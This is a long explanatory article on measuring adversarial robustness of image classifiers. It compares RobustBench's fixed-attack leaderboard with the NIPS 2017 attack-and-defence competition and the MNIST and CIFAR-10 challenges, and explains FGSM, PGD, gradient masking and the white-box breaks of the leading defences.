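# RobustBench compared with one-off adversarial robustness competitions in image classification

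## Adversarial examples and the difficulty of measuring robustness

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes an image's pixel values and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. The change can be too small for a person to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and this changed the label returned by GoogLeNet, a strong network of the time.

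A model is robust to the extent that it still labels images correctly after an attacker alters them to cause errors. Since 2017 researchers have organised public tests of robustness. Some were one-off competitions with a closing date and a final ranking. Others were leaderboards that accept new results with no closing date; RobustBench, launched in 2020, is the best known. These tests often use two small image datasets, MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes).

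Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation for why tiny changes to an image can matter, using a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values (32 × 32 pixels, three colours each). With an average weight of 0.01 and a change of 0.03 per value, each input adds about 0.0003 to the total, and all of them together add about 0.9. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

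### What a threat model fixes

A claim that a model is robust can be tested only if it comes with a threat model, which states what an attacker may change and what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and points out that without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. The claim is trivially false if, for example, the attacker may paint over the whole image.

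In most of the tests discussed here, an attack succeeds if it causes any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must cause a particular wrong label.

Researchers usually define an attacker's capability by a perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, which is the largest change allowed. Under the L-infinity norm, the budget is the most that any single pixel value may change. An 8-bit colour image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and researchers commonly divide these by 255 to scale them from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each number up or down by as much as 8 steps, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. A red value of 3 may rise to 11 but fall only to 0, since the result must still be a valid image. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the clipping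 that enforces this. The limit applies to each number separately, so the attacker may change all 3,072 numbers in a 32×32 image at once. Papers write this budget as 8/255, 0.031 or 8.

The right budget depends on the images. On MNIST a common choice is 0.3 of the range, ten times as much, because the digits are nearly pure black and white and stay legible. The budget can't usefully exceed 0.5, though. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) noted in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker could then turn every image into the same flat grey, which no classifier could label.

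Attacks limited to a perturbation budget do not closely resemble what a real attacker would do, as Carlini and colleagues concede. They defend such budgets because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too, and because the precise definition makes careful work possible.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights. In a transfer attack, which is a form of black-box attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on one model and uses them against another whose weights are unknown. This works because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), the experimenters trained digit classifiers on services run by Amazon and Google, sent each 800 queries, and used the outputs to train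 a substitute model of their own. Amazon's classifier then mislabelled 96.19% of the examples built on the substitute, and Google's mislabelled 88.94%.

Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming the white-box case, following the old security principle that a system should stay safe even when its design is public. White-box robustness implies black-box robustness, but not the reverse.

### Building an attack, and training against it

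Most attacks use the gradient of the network's loss function. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is large when the network with weights $\theta$ gives a poor answer for image $x$ with true label $y$. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

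$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss. The attacker keeps only the gradient's sign and moves every value by the full budget in one step. This is the best move if the loss is linear across the whole budget, but the loss often curves within that range.

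Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes, and $\Pi$ is a projection that brings the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. For the L-infinity norm, the projection clips each value. The attacker usually starts from a random point inside the budget and may restart from several others.

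How much the choice of attack matters shows in the results that Mądry and colleagues published for a single CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a copy trained on ordinary images | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
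| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

Every row uses the same network and budget. Anyone who stopped at the second row would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

This network owed its resistance to adversarial training, that is, training a model on adversarial examples generated against it during training. Mądry and colleagues stated it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

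The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change $\delta$ that most increases the loss on an image. The defender solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data. In practice, the programmer runs PGD on each batch of training images (seven steps for the CIFAR-10 network), then updates the weights on the results as if they were ordinary images.

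The attack used in adversarial training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network on examples from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), it reached 95.1% accuracy against FGSM, higher than its 90.3% on unmodified images. Its accuracy against projected gradient descent (PGD) was 0.0%. FGSM produces such a narrow range of changes that the network learned to recognise them.

### Why a measured score is an upper bound

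Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after an attack. It is meant to estimate the share that the model would classify correctly under every allowed change. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a perturbation limit of 8/255 lets each take up to 17 values, so there are up to $17^{3072}$ images to check, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Carlini and colleagues describe exact robustness as computable in principle but usually intractable in practice.

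Evaluators estimate robustness by attacking a set of test images and counting those the model still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable on that image, but a failed attack may have missed a change that would have fooled it. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the model's true robustness on those images, provided that the evaluator kept to the permitted size of change, and a better attack may lower it. Running several attacks and counting an image as vulnerable if any of them succeeds tightens the bound but doesn't remove the uncertainty. Some methods prove a lower bound, but Carlini and colleagues found in 2019 that these worked mainly for networks designed with the proof in mind, and that the guarantees were often far weaker than the estimated robustness of the best unproven defences.

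The gap between measured and true robustness matters mostly because it varies between models. The main reason it varies is gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow et al., 2018) describes this as breaking the attacker's optimiser while leaving the boundaries between classes roughly where they were. A designer may mask gradients deliberately or by accident.

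Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, illustrates the difficulty of measuring robustness. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A very small change in the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so plain gradient descent has no gradient to follow. Its designers built a special attack to get round this and measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or 80% with adversarial training added. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) ran the network as designed but used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute gradients. The 50% fell to 0%, and the 80% to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% against the same budget, so adding the encoding had weakened the model even though it made the measured accuracy much higher.

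The original evaluation's own results suggested that its white-box attack was too weak. That attack left accuracy at 80%, while examples transferred from another model cut it to 67%. An attacker who knows the weights should never do worse than one who doesn't. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* reported an earlier case, in which direct attacks on one adversarially trained network succeeded 10.12% of the time and transferred attacks succeeded 38.54% of the time.

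Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence may be masking its gradients: black-box attacks beat white-box ones, single-step attacks beat iterative ones, random search finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none, a larger perturbation budget does not make attacks more successful, and an attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports an instance of the last sign. An iterative attack on a small network left 16% accuracy at a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the whole image and should reduce accuracy to zero. The signs are useful grounds for suspicion, but a defence that shows none of them may still be masking its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warned of this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), after other researchers had begun to treat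 the list as a sufficient test.

Gradient masking was common. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on it, and they broke six of the seven completely and one in part. They recommended adaptive attacks, each designed for a single defence by someone who knows how it works and is limited only by the threat model. Researchers took up the advice, but in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen newer defences they examined, nearly all of which had been tested with adaptive attacks by their designers. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

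Any fixed set of attacks will probably overrate some models. Two cases support this for AutoAttack, the set of four attacks, run without tuning, that RobustBench uses to score models. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) reports 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack for a CIFAR-10 defence that combines predictions from several noisy copies of the image. Ordinary PGD with 500 steps reduced this to 54.0%. Adversarial examples built on a version without the defence's unusual voting rule, then transferred to the full defence, reduced it to 32.6%, and averaging gradients over the random noise, with further tuning, reduced it to about 11%. The sample was only 100 images, but a drop of 50 points is much too large to be sampling error. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop from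 58.61% under AutoAttack to 29.52% under its own attack for another defence. That model has an extra "dummy" output for each class, which it converts back to the true label, so an attack that only pushes the image into the dummy output doesn't cause an error.

I would not conclude from this that fixed attacks are worthless.

Adversarially trained models have held up much better than other defences. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the figures Mądry and colleagues had reported, and Zhang and colleagues write that unproven defences all end up broken, with the notable exception of adversarial training. A standard attack may measure the robustness of adversarially trained models fairly accurately.

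Attackers also make mistakes. The first version of an evaluation by some of the team behind the 2024 result had a bug that let changes to the images grow to ten times the permitted size, which made the defence look weaker than it was. The defence's designer found the bug. For the corrected version, the evaluators saved the finished images to disk and checked them with a separate program.

### What a public test can hold fixed

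Kurakin and colleagues concluded from these difficulties that people who propose a defence are badly placed to test it. They choose the attacks, may run them poorly, and have little incentive to make them succeed. In a public test, someone else does part of this work, and the organiser has to decide which conditions to hold fixed.

A competition can keep the model fixed. The organiser publishes a trained network, and participants submit attacks or the resulting adversarial images. Mądry and colleagues did this with their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Each better attack brings the estimate of robustness closer to the true value, but only for that network.

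RobustBench tests submitted models against a fixed set of attacks. Scores from different years are therefore comparable, but a model with masked gradients can rank too high until someone tests it with a different kind of attack.

In the competition held with the NIPS 2017 conference, participants submitted both attacks and defences, and the organisers ran them against each other. Every defence therefore faced attacks that its designers had not chosen, but its score depended on who else took part.

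Comparing how long such tests stayed active requires counting entries and submissions separately. An entry is any row in a ranking, and a submission is an entry sent in by people other than the organisers. In a competition the two counts are nearly the same, apart from any baselines that the organisers supply. They can differ widely on a leaderboard, because the organisers may score published models and add the rows themselves. A leaderboard that grows for years may therefore reflect steady outside interest or the work of its maintainers.

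RobustBench kept receiving models for years after its launch, while contests on the same problem closed and published a final ranking. This is partly because RobustBench had no closing date, but staying open does not by itself attract entries. The scoring method, the effort required to enter, the organisers' own work and the state of research at the time may each have mattered too, and RobustBench and the contests differ in several of these respects at once.

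## The NIPS 2017 attack and defence competition

Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, organised a competition on adversarial examples for NIPS 2017, a large machine-learning conference. Teams submitted attacks and defences as programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the organisers announced the competition in May 2017, opened it in early July and accepted final submissions until 1 October. Teams could get trial results in three optional rounds, on 1 August, 1 September and 15 September. Kaggle, a data-science contest website, took the uploads and hosted the leaderboard, while the programs ran on 100 of Google's cloud machines.

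The competition had three tracks. In the non-targeted attack track, a program received photographs and returned altered versions meant to make an unknown classifier mislabel them. In the targeted track, the program also received a label for each photograph and succeeded only if the classifier returned that label. In the defence track, entrants submitted classifiers to withstand these attacks. Attackers could not query the defences while building their images and were not given the defences' weights, so they had to rely on transfer attacks. The final round had 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences.

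The organisers collected new photographs so that no team could have trained on them. They labelled the photographs with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large public image collection, so that teams could start from existing ImageNet classifiers and spend their time on the adversarial part of the problem. One such classifier proposed a label for each photograph, and the organisers checked the labels by hand. They gave participants 1,000 of the images at the start for development and kept another 5,000 secret for the final round.

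This procedure probably made the images easier than ImageNet's own, because the check may have excluded photographs that the classifier mislabelled. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that the baseline defence network was 97.9% accurate on the unaltered competition images. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) reports 76.9% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet validation images for a related network trained in the same way. A score of 95% in the competition is therefore not comparable with 95% on ImageNet.

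The organisers split the images into batches of 100 and drew a perturbation budget for each batch at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. Each attack program received the budget along with the images, and the organisers clipped any pixel change that exceeded it. Every submission had 500 seconds per batch. Attacks scored no points for images they failed to return in time, and defences scored none for images they failed to label.

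### Scores as averages over the other entrants

A defence earned one point for each adversarial image that it labelled correctly. Its score was

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[\,d(a(I_k)) = y_k\,\big]$$

where $I_k$ is the $k$-th of $N$ images, $y_k$ is its true label, $a(I_k)$ is the version that attack $a$ produced, and the square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. $A$ is the set of all attacks, targeted and non-targeted, that processed every image without crashing or running out of time.

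The score of a non-targeted attack mirrors this:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{|D|\,N}\sum_{d \in D}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[\,d(a(I_k)) \neq y_k\,\big]$$

$D$ is the set of defences that labelled every image they received. For a targeted attack, the bracketed condition is that the defence returned the target label. Each score is therefore an average over the other competitors' entries.

The published results show how large the two sets were. The winning defence earned 691,044 points and a score of 0.953164. Dividing the points by the score gives a maximum of 725,000 points, or 145 attacks times 5,000 images. Teams had submitted 156 attacks, so 11 evidently failed on some images and were left out of the calculation. The winning non-targeted attack earned 410,363 points and a score of 0.781644, which implies a maximum of 525,000 points, or 105 of the 107 defences.

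After the competition, the organisers also computed a worst-case score for each defence, which is its lowest accuracy against any single attack. This score did not affect the ranking.

| Rank | Team | Average score | Score against worst attack | Seconds per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% | 51 |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% | 126 |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% | 97 |
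| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% | 87 |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% | 129 |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% | 17 |
| 56 | Organisers' baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% | 17 |

Of the 107 defences, the one ranked 24th had the highest worst-case score. Its average score was 8 points lower than the winner's, but its worst-case score was 42 points higher.

The defences' average scores were high partly because many of the attacks were weak, so a defence could earn most of its points against attacks that no serious attacker would choose. Kurakin and colleagues describe targeted attacks as much weaker than non-targeted ones, and 65 of the 156 attacks were targeted. Among the 91 non-targeted attacks, the organisers' baseline, the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) published in 2014, ranked 44th, so about half fooled the defences less often than it did.

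A different mix of entrants could have changed the winner. The winning defence earned 592 points on the 5,000 images from the attack that hurt it most, while Moraes's defence, which placed 24th, earned at least 2,679 points against every attack. If 29 more teams had submitted copies of the attack that hurt the winner most, the winner's total would have risen to about 708,200 and Moraes's to at least 709,700, putting Moraes's defence ahead.

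The attack rankings had the same weakness. The winning non-targeted attack fooled the defences 78.2% of the time on average, but it fooled the most resistant defence only 13.6% of the time. The runner-up, by Sangxia Huang, had almost the same average (77.7%) and the highest worst-case rate of any attack (34.1%). A third party re-ranked the non-targeted attacks with a method modelled on PageRank, Google's formula for ranking web pages, which gives more weight to links from important pages. The fourth-placed attack, by the team iwiwi, came first in the new ranking. Kurakin and colleagues took this as a sign that it was especially effective against strong defences.

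Even the worst-case figures overstate robustness, because the organisers used the single attack with the lowest total. Athalye and colleagues recommend using the best attack for each image instead. More importantly, no attacker had access to the finished defence, so nobody had tried to exploit its particular weaknesses.

### Why a late entry had no place in the ranking

A defence finished in November 2017 could get a score comparable with the others only if someone ran it on all 725,000 adversarial images from the final round. This required either the stored images or the 145 attack programs and the secret photographs. At the winner's speed of 51 seconds per batch, the 7,250 batches would take a little over four days on one machine, or about an hour for an organisation with a hundred. A defence that used the full 500 seconds allowed per batch would take 42 days on one machine.

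The new defence would also join the set $D$ used to score the attacks, so every attack would need a new score. The winning non-targeted attack led Huang's second-placed attack by 2,514 points, about half of the 5,000 that one defence can contribute. If Huang's attack fooled the new defence 51 percentage points more often than the winner's did, the two would swap places. A late attack would affect the defence ranking in the same way, and someone would have to run all the defences on its images.

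The organisers could have avoided this by scoring late defences against the 145 stored attacks and leaving the attack rankings unchanged. The scores would then be comparable in a narrow sense, but late entrants would have an advantage. Several of the leading teams published their code, so a designer could tune a new defence to those attacks. The original defenders had to prepare for attacks they hadn't seen, which was the main reason for holding a competition. That uncertainty depended on attackers and defenders working at the same time, so it ended when the competition closed.

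Attackers and defenders responded to each other during the development rounds. The fourth-placed defence, by the team erko, replaced each pixel with the median of a 2-by-2-pixel window before passing the image to several adversarially trained networks. This removes isolated extreme values, which adversarial changes often contain. Other teams then developed smoother perturbations that survived the filter and fooled such defences as much as 50 to 60% of the time. Entries improved on the organisers' baselines from round to round in all three tracks.

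### The winning denoiser

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks. Its defence was a denoiser, a neural network that estimated the adversarial change in an image and subtracted it before the image reached a classifier. Liao and colleagues, who belonged to the team, built the denoiser on a U-Net, a type of network that compresses an image in stages and then restores it to full size, with direct links between matching stages to preserve fine detail.

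Liao and colleagues found that training a denoiser to match the original photograph pixel by pixel barely helped. At a budget of 16/255, against attacks built on the undefended classifier, the denoiser cut the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. The remaining error grew as it passed through the classifier's layers, and by the last layer it was nearly as large as the error from the adversarial image before denoising.

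They therefore changed what the denoiser was trained to match. Let $f_l(x)$ be the output of layer $l$ of the classifier for a clean image $x$, and let $\hat{x}$ be the denoised version of the adversarial image. The new training loss was

$$\big\lVert f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \big\rVert_1$$

which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two outputs. The denoiser now had to produce an image that the classifier treated like the original, whether or not it looked like the original. In one version, $l$ was the layer of logits, the scores that a network gives to each class before it converts them into probabilities. Another version used the last convolutional layer. The classifier's own weights stayed fixed.

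The table gives Liao and colleagues' results for Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, on adversarial images with a perturbation size of 16/255. They generated the first set of attacks using the undefended Inception v3, alone or with two other networks also used to train the denoiser. They generated the second set using a network kept out of training.

| Defence | Unaltered images | Attacks built on the undefended classifier | Attacks built on an unseen network |
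|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.4% | 41.0% |
| Denoiser trained on pixels | 75.3% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Denoiser trained on logits | 76.2% | 69.2% | 72.2% |

Ensemble adversarial training, the method behind the competition's baseline defence, trains a network on adversarial examples generated using both that network and several others. Liao and colleagues' denoiser did better and needed far less data. They trained it on 210,000 images made from 30,000 photographs, while the adversarially trained network used all 1.2 million images in ImageNet.

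The denoised images contained more pixel noise than the adversarial images they came from. Liao and colleagues concluded that the denoiser worked partly by adding its own changes, which pushed the classifier back towards the right answer. This should have been a warning, because an attacker can also manipulate a network that steers a classifier with small changes.

For the competition, the team trained a separate denoiser for each of four public networks, two of which were adversarially trained. They used the version of the denoiser based on the last convolutional layer. The training images came from 14 kinds of attack, all at the largest budget. The entry averaged the four networks' logits and chose the class with the highest average. It was also more than a third faster than any of the next four defences.

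### The randomisation defence

The second-place defence, by the team iyswim, needed no further training of its already trained network. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes two random steps before classification. The program first enlarges the 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels a side. It then places the result at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame and fills the rest with zeros. This gives 12,528 possible arrangements of one image.

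The defence relied on the idea that an iterative attack fits its changes so closely to one network and one arrangement of pixels that a small shift makes them ineffective. The designers' experiments supported this for attackers who ignored the random steps. The Carlini and Wagner attack, which iteratively searches for the smallest change that fools a network, reduced Inception v3's accuracy from 100% to 0% on images it normally classified correctly. With the random steps in front, accuracy on the same adversarial images was 96.9%. The defence helped less against FGSM, whose cruder changes survive resizing better. At a budget of 10/255, it raised accuracy only from 33.0% to 52.4%.

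Xie and colleagues also tested a considerably stronger attacker, who knew about the random steps and built each image to fool 21 chosen arrangements at once. Against this attacker, Inception v3 kept 62.9% accuracy under the Carlini and Wagner attack and 32.8% under FGSM at 10/255. They did not test an attack on all 12,528 arrangements, which they called "computationally impossible".

Their entry put the random steps in front of the baseline defence's network and averaged its predictions over 30 random arrangements of each image. The network alone scored 77.3% and placed 56th, and these changes raised the score to 92.4%.

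### The momentum attack

TSAIL's winning attack addressed a weakness of iterative attacks. Many small steps work very well against the network that supplies the gradients, but the resulting images transfer poorly to others. One-step attacks transfer better but often fail even against the original network. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, kept the small steps and added a running total of past gradients:

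$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The attack starts from the original image and a running total of gradients, $g_0 = 0$. At each step it computes the gradient, divides it by the sum of its absolute values so that no single step dominates, and adds it to the previous total multiplied by a decay factor $\mu$. If $\mu$ is 0, this is the ordinary iterative attack. The step size $\alpha$ is the budget divided by the number of steps, so the total change to the image can't exceed the budget.

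Suppose the gradient at one pixel value is +3, −1, +3 and −1 over four steps, after rescaling. An ordinary iterative attack uses only the sign of the current gradient, so it moves the value up, down, up and down, ending where it began. The momentum attack uses the sign of a running total. With $\mu = 1$, that total is 3, 2, 5 and 4, so the attack moves the value up four times. Dong and colleagues argue that this steadier path keeps the attack out of small local peaks of the loss that exist only in one network.

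When adversarial images were generated using Inception v3, FGSM succeeded against that network 72.3% of the time, and the ordinary and momentum iterative attacks both succeeded every time. Against Inception v4, which the attacker had not used, FGSM succeeded 28.2% of the time, the ordinary iterative attack 22.8% and the momentum attack 48.8%. Against the competition's baseline network, momentum raised the iterative attack's success rate only from 4.1% to 7.8%.

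For the competition, the team attacked eight networks at once, using a weighted average of their logits, with ten steps and $\mu = 1$, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another one. The eight included the baseline network, which was also part of the first- and second-placed defences. The rules hid the defences from attackers, but attackers could guess much of what was inside because many teams had built theirs from the same few public networks.

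The targeted track depended on this even more. TSAIL found that its targeted examples did not transfer, so it attacked several commonly used networks directly. It won with a success rate of 40.2%, probably because many defences contained those networks. Every targeted attack failed completely against at least one defence.

The team iwiwi, whose non-targeted attack placed fourth, took a quite different approach. It trained a network to convert a photograph into an adversarial image, using gradients from the baseline network as an extra input. The attack took 76 seconds per batch and scored within 1.3 points of the winner, which took 423 of the 500 seconds allowed.

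### White-box tests of the two leading defences

Within months, other researchers attacked both defences using knowledge of how they worked. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) treated the denoiser and the classifier behind it as one network and ran projected gradient descent (PGD) on it. Accuracy fell to 0% at a budget of 2/255, half the smallest budget in the competition. The same model had kept 75% accuracy against examples transferred from the undefended classifier. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) repeated the test at a budget of 4/255, using the code and trained model that the designers had released. Accuracy again fell to 0%, and PGD could also make the model return any chosen label on every image tested.

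Neither team needed a new method for this. The denoiser is an ordinary differentiable network, so anyone with its weights could compute its gradients. Liao and colleagues had reported results for "white-box" attacks, but those attacks used only the classifier's gradients and ignored the denoiser. They concede in a footnote that these are properly called oblivious attacks. Athalye and Carlini object that resistance to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence is of little use, because any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be present.

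An attack that Xie and colleagues had thought impractical broke the randomisation defence. Instead of fooling all 12,528 arrangements at once, an attacker can draw a few at random at each step and average their gradients, much as ordinary training uses small random batches of data. Uesato and colleagues used this kind of sampling to cut accuracy from 36% to about 1% at 2/255. Athalye and colleagues cut it from 32.8% to 0.0% at about 8/255 and obtained their target label on every image. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten random trials.

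These tests covered the main idea of each defence rather than the exact competition entries. The winning entry averaged four networks with four denoisers. The second-placed entry used an adversarially trained network, which both evaluations of the randomisation defence left out. The full entry might therefore have kept a little more accuracy than the tested versions.

The competition may still have measured robustness well under its own threat model, in which attackers had no access to the defences. Uesato and colleagues accept that the denoiser was real progress against such attackers, and Kurakin and colleagues state in their report that defences based on filtering an image had already failed against attackers who knew about them. But the score could not distinguish a model with few adversarial examples from one whose adversarial examples merely differed from those of public networks. Uesato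 and colleagues explain that the success of a transfer attack depends on how similar the two models are, so putting an unfamiliar component in front of a classifier can defeat transferred examples without removing the classifier's weaknesses. The winner's score of 95.3% against 145 attacks therefore largely reflected how much it differed from the models used to create them.

### What researchers still use

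The competition's ranking ended with the final round, and Kurakin later helped organise a new contest, the *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018). Two products of the 2017 competition have lasted much longer, both in research on attacks.

The momentum attack became a standard component of transfer attacks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review that tests many transfer attacks under common conditions, uses it as the default base for most other techniques. The review uses a perturbation budget of 16/255, the largest in the competition, and a step size of 1.6/255, which is that budget divided by TSAIL's ten steps.

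The 1,000 development images are also still in use. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) names the NIPS 2017 competition as the source of its main test set of 1,000 images. It says the images come from the 2012 ImageNet challenge, but the organisers, who are the better authority, say they collected new photographs. The review's test set also matches the competition's format, with 1,000 images of 299 by 299 pixels, each with a true label and a target label. *IDATA* (2026) calls the "ImageNet-Compatible Dataset" a standard benchmark for transferability, and its targets include the network that was the competition's baseline defence.

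A paper that describes its test set as "ImageNet-compatible" did not necessarily use the competition's images. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) uses the term for 1,000 images drawn from ImageNet's validation data.

A researcher can download the 1,000 images, run a new attack on public networks and compare it with the momentum attack in an afternoon, without the organisers' help. A new defence could not be ranked among the 107 defences in this way.

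## The MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges, 2017 to 2022

Two contests, one using the MNIST digits and the other CIFAR-10, opened in the same summer as the NIPS 2017 competition. In each, the organisers scored every attack against one network that never changed, so a late entry could not alter other teams' scores, which it would have done in the NIPS competition.

Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT ran both challenges. In their 2017 paper on adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues argued that secure neural networks were within reach and invited other researchers to attack theirs. They hoped to measure the networks' robustness more accurately and perhaps to prompt new kinds of attack.

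For the MNIST challenge, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network adversarially and published its architecture and training code, but kept the trained weights and the random seed secret. They also published the SHA-256 hash of the weights file, a 64-character string computed from its contents. Nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same hash, so once the organisers released the weights, anyone could check that the network had not changed during the contest. The organisers used the same arrangement for CIFAR-10.

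An entrant altered the 10,000 images of the public test set, saved them as a single array and emailed the file to the organisers. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The organisers ran a script that checked the images against these limits and measured the network's accuracy on them, then replied with this accuracy and the network's prediction for every image.

An attack that beat all earlier ones went to the top of a public table. The organisers did not promise a place to weaker attacks, but reserved the right to list one if it was of a new type. The tables therefore don't show how many people attempted an attack.

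Entrants sent images instead of programs, so the organisers only had to classify 10,000 small images per entry. The challenges set no time limit on an attack, unlike the NIPS competition.

### Attacks on the secret networks

While the weights were secret, entrants had to rely on transfer attacks. The organisers opened the MNIST table on 28 June 2017 with four of their own. They built these on two public networks, one trained on ordinary images and the other trained adversarially. The strongest attack reduced the secret network's accuracy to 96.08%. A day later Florian Tramèr, a researcher on adversarial examples, lowered it to 94.36% with a one-step attack. On 5 July he lowered it to 93.54% by adversarially training three copies of the network and running projected gradient descent (PGD) against all three.

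The organisers planned to run the contest for about two months, but on 14 September they extended it to 15 October because interest had grown. The best entry arrived on 25 September. It used AdvGAN, a method that trains one neural network to generate image changes that fool another, and reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 92.76%. Mądry and colleagues had reported more than 95% against transfer attacks, so outside testing lowered the estimate by a few percentage points.

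On CIFAR-10, the table for this phase listed no attacks by outsiders. The organisers' best attack, built on a public network adversarially trained in the same way as the secret one, reduced the secret network's accuracy to 63.39%. It was probably hard to beat because the public network was such a close substitute. The organisers' attacks built on that network left accuracy between 63.39% and 67.25%, while the one they built on an ordinary network left it at 85.23%.

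The organisers stopped accepting black-box entries for MNIST on 15 October 2017 and for CIFAR-10 on 10 December, and then released both networks' weights. Standard PGD attacks that used the weights reduced accuracy to 89.62% on MNIST and 47.04% on CIFAR-10. Keeping the weights secret had therefore raised accuracy under attack by about 3 percentage points on MNIST and 16 on CIFAR-10.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) showed in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* that much of the CIFAR-10 gap came from the ban on querying the network. Their attack, SignHunter, treated the released networks as black boxes but could make 5,000 queries per image, each of which returned the value of the loss. SignHunter starts with a guess at whether to raise or lower each pixel value. It reverses the whole guess and keeps the reversal if the loss is at least as high as before, then does the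 same for each half of the image, each quarter, and so on.

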